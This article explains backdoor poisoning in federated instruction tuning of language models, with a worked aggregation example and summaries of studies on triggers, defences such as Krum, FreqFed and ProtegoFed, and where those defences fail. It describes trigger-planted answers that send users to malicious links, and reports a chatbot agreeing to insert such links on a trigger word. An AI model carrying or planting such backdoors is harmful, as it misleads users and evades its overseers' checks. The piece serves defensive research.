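Suppose ten clients have 100 examples each, and 60 of the 1,000 examples are poisoned. The backdoor depends on a single parameter. Each poisoned example adds 0.01 to its client's update for that parameter, and clean examples don't change it. The table shows what happens when the 60 poisoned examples are split among different numbers of clients, with Krum set to tolerate three corrupt clients.

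| Clients with poison | Poisoned examples each | Update from each of them | Mean | Median and Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The mean depends only on the total amount of poison. The median and Krum remove the poison completely when one or three clients hold it. When six clients hold it, both rules return more poison than the mean, because the four clean clients are the minority. When all ten hold it, every update is the same, so the server can't detect the poison by comparing them.

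Clipping doesn't help, since none of these updates is unusually large. FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, but it would probably give these clients high trust scores, because each update comes mostly from clean data and points in a similar direction to the server's own.

### Instruction tuning and LoRA

The main evidence on this problem comes from language models. These models first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text. *Instruction tuning* then trains them on pairs of instructions and good answers, so they answer a question instead of continuing the text. In federated instruction tuning, the clients are usually organisations that have each collected such pairs and don't want to share them.

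Sending a whole model with billions of parameters in every round would be slow, so clients usually exchange small add-on matrices instead. The standard method is *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). It freezes a weight matrix W of the original model and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a *rank* of 4, A has four rows and B has four columns, so together they contain only 32,768 numbers, or 0.2% as many. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction is zero at first. Clients train A and B, and the server averages them.

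Averaging A and B separately can give a different result from averaging the corrections. If one client has A = B = 1 and another has A = B = −1, both corrections equal 1, but the averaged matrices give a correction of 0. In practice the difference should be smaller, because all clients start each round from the same A and B.

### Honest clients with poisoned examples

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (February 2026) tests the case in which every client is honest. Ten clients tuned the language models Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B for 100 rounds with LoRA matrices of rank 4. They used questions from the TriviaQA and SimpleQuestions datasets, split i.i.d. among the clients.

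The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a set of meaningless letter strings such as "cf". The poisoned answers told the user to click on a malicious link. With 10% of the data poisoned and scattered throughout the training set, the attack success rate was between 92.8% and 99.5% for every combination of model, dataset and trigger. The rate was still above 70% when 2% of every client's data was poisoned.

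The study also varies a parameter ρ, which is easy to misread. It is the share of clients that hold any poisoned data, not the share of the data that is poisoned. (One passage calls it the malicious client ratio, although the study assumes that no client is malicious.)

As the share of clients with poisoned data (ρ) rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the attack success rate under plain averaging rose from below 1% to above 60%. The test kept the poison ratio at 10%, which apparently means that 10% of each affected client's data was poisoned. If so, the poisoned share of all the data rose from 1% to 4%, and the extra poison may partly explain the higher success rate.

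Spreading the poison over more clients may itself strengthen the attack. At ρ = 0.4, four clients held about 4% of all the data as poison, and the attack's success rate passed 60%. With half as much poison spread over all ten clients, it passed 70%. A client with a lot of poison may learn the backdoor quickly, after which its remaining poisoned examples hardly change its update. The example above does not include this effect.

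Of the three defences the study tested, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate near zero while ρ was below 0.5, but both failed above that. FreqFed is a filter that breaks each update into frequency components and clusters the clients by these. FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a rule such as the median, let the success rate climb even when ρ was below 0.5. Since the total amount of poison probably grew with ρ, the test doesn't isolate the effect of spreading it. Still, one would expect rules that rely on a clean majority to fail once affected clients outnumber clean ones.

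### Filtering examples instead of updates

The same three researchers and several others followed this up with a larger test and a defence in *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They divided four question-answering datasets among 25 clients and poisoned 10% of each client's data, which on three of the datasets meant 20 of a client's 200 examples. They used four kinds of trigger, including one with no fixed words, in which the whole question imitates the style of the Bible. The table shows how often each defence left the attack success rate above 90%.

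| Defence | Settings above 90%, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Krum | 12 |
| Median | 12 |
| Trimmed mean | 13 |
| FreqFed | 13 |
| FoundationFL | 8 |
| ProtegoFed | 0 |

The robust rules made little difference overall, and in one setting the median raised the attack's success rate from 78% to 91%. On one dataset, however, the Bible-style trigger worked 99% of the time with no defence but at most 20% of the time with any of the five existing defences for federated learning.

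ProtegoFed looks for poisoned examples on the clients before training begins:

1. Each client computes the gradient of every example for one LoRA matrix in the model's last layer and converts it into frequency components.
2. It clusters its examples by these components and sends the server the average of the largest cluster.
3. The server clusters the averages from all clients and sends back the average of the largest group.
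4. Each client clusters its examples again, this time with the server's average among them. It keeps only the cluster that contains this average.

The poisoned examples attach one fixed answer to many different questions. A model learns this simple pattern faster than the varied clean answers, so poisoned examples produce distinctive gradients. The clients found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all 16 settings. When the data contained no poison, the filter reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

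The filter still needs clean data to outnumber poisoned data, but within a client's examples rather than across clients. Zhao and colleagues report that it fails if most examples on every client are poisoned. It can still work when many clients have mostly poisoned data, if their poison differs. In one test, 30% of clients had data mostly poisoned with one attacker's trigger, and another 30% had data mostly poisoned with a second attacker's. The clean clients were the largest group, at 40%, and the filter found 98.8% of the poisoned data.

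The clients must also be willing to run the filter. When 40% of them were malicious and refused, the attack success rate was about 40%. Adding FreqFed on the server brought the rate to zero, so the two methods complement each other.

### How likely is such contamination?

In these experiments, the researchers poisoned the data themselves, so the results show what happens if most clients hold poisoned examples for the same backdoor, but not how often real clients hold such examples.

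The February study offers a conversation with ChatGPT as a real case. A user asked the chatbot to add a sentence with a malicious link whenever a question contained words like "Firstly", and it complied. This shows that a chat log can contain a suitable poisoned example, but not that any company has trained a model on such a log or that ordinary data cleaning would miss the example. The study also states that most public datasets contain natural triggers, but the work it cites for this is about images.

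Dividing one poisoned dataset evenly among the clients also gives them all the same trigger with the same answer. Real organisations may draw on different sources. The danger is greatest where they all use the same public chat logs or crowd-sourced data. According to the study, earlier work suggests that an attacker can poison such sources for $100 or less.

An attacker may need only a small amount of poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers fine-tuned an already trained model to obey harmful requests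 after a trigger, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data.

Souly and colleagues trained their models centrally. If the finding also holds for federated tuning, adding clean clients would not weaken the attack. But they also found that an attack needs more poisoned examples when many of them are in the same training step, perhaps because the model has to learn the backdoor over a series of steps. Clients in federated learning train in parallel, so an attack there might need more poisoned examples in total.

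### Tests with malicious clients

Federated language models also face the more familiar attack, in which only a minority of clients are malicious. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five attacks on three models with about seven billion parameters. Up to four of the ten clients were malicious, and all ten took part in each of the 20 rounds.

The defence, like FoolsGold, relies on malicious updates being unusually similar to each other. The server links any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It describes each client by three numbers that measure its position in the resulting network, clusters the clients by these numbers and excludes the outliers.

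In one task, the backdoor made a Llama model give negative answers. The attacks succeeded between 49% and 88% of the time against FLAME and between 53% and 94% against FreqFed, but never against FedGraph. FLAME detected fewer than a third of the malicious clients in every attack and flagged about half of the honest ones. FedGraph detected 95.5% of the malicious clients and flagged 2.3% of the honest ones.

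FreqFed failed in this study, although it had done well in the February study when 40% of clients held poisoned data. In this study, the malicious clients enlarged their updates slightly and the data were heterogeneous, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell what caused the failure.

The FedGraph results call for some caution. Chen and colleagues state that it consistently reduces attack success below 10%, but one attack meant to make the model answer forbidden questions still worked 21% of the time. Their check of ordinary performance also looks wrong. It uses *perplexity*, roughly the number of next words (or pieces of words) that the model treats as equally likely. With plain averaging, perplexity was about 256,000, which is worse than picking at random from the model's whole vocabulary. Either the training had broken down or the measurement was faulty.

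FedGraph would probably not stop poisoned data that is spread across most clients. It assumes that more than half of the clients are clean, and if every client holds the same poisoned data, there is no separate group for the server to exclude.

The server may also be malicious. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes an attack in which the server plants a backdoor using training text leaked through the clients' gradients. Robust aggregation can't prevent this because the server performs the aggregation.

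### Checks in open training networks

Some networks let strangers help train a large language model over the internet. As in federated learning, participants train on their own machines and the network averages the results. But the training data are public, so the network can check contributions in ways that would be impossible if the data were private.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages. Anyone with enough hardware could join. A scoring system called Gauntlet, which *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced with a smaller run, decided whose updates counted:

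- A validator applied some participants' updates to the model and measured how much each reduced the error on a small sample of data.
- It compared the improvement on the data assigned to a participant with the improvement on other data. Participants who improved the model more on the other data got a negative score, which discourages copying.
- It checked that every participant was active and in step with the current model.
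- The network scaled updates relative to their median length, so that no single participant could dominate.

The finished model scored about as well as Llama-2-70B, a centrally trained model of similar size, on several standard tests. This shows that open participation can produce a capable model. The result is not evidence about backdoors, since none of the four checks tests for them. An update that reduces ordinary error and also contains a backdoor could pass all four. The second check may even reward a participant for learning poison already in its assigned text.

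Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, rely more on controlling the software and the averaging. Their company, Pluralis, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters with help from 330 outside machines. A gatekeeper program verifies each newcomer's software package "to prevent malicious behavior". Each machine holds only one of seven parts of the model, and only machines run by Pluralis compute the averages. A contributor's machine shuts itself down if it produces invalid numbers or misses two of its last three rounds of averaging.

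Most of these measures protect against unreliable machines. The run uses an ordinary weighted average, so protection against a deliberately harmful contributor depends mainly on the software check. Avraham and colleagues state that the run "was not decentralized", because it needed Pluralis's own machines.

When a network splits a model into parts in this way, a participant can also tamper with the intermediate results passed between them. *SENTINEL* (2026) places trusted verifiers between the parts to detect this. In its experiments, the verifiers had an F1 score above 90%, meaning they caught most of the tampering and raised few false alarms.

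A participant who correctly processes poisoned text should pass such a check, because the results are correct for the text they were assigned. The remedy is to clean the text before handing it out. The operator of an open network can do this centrally because the text is public, but the server in federated learning has to leave the cleaning to the clients.
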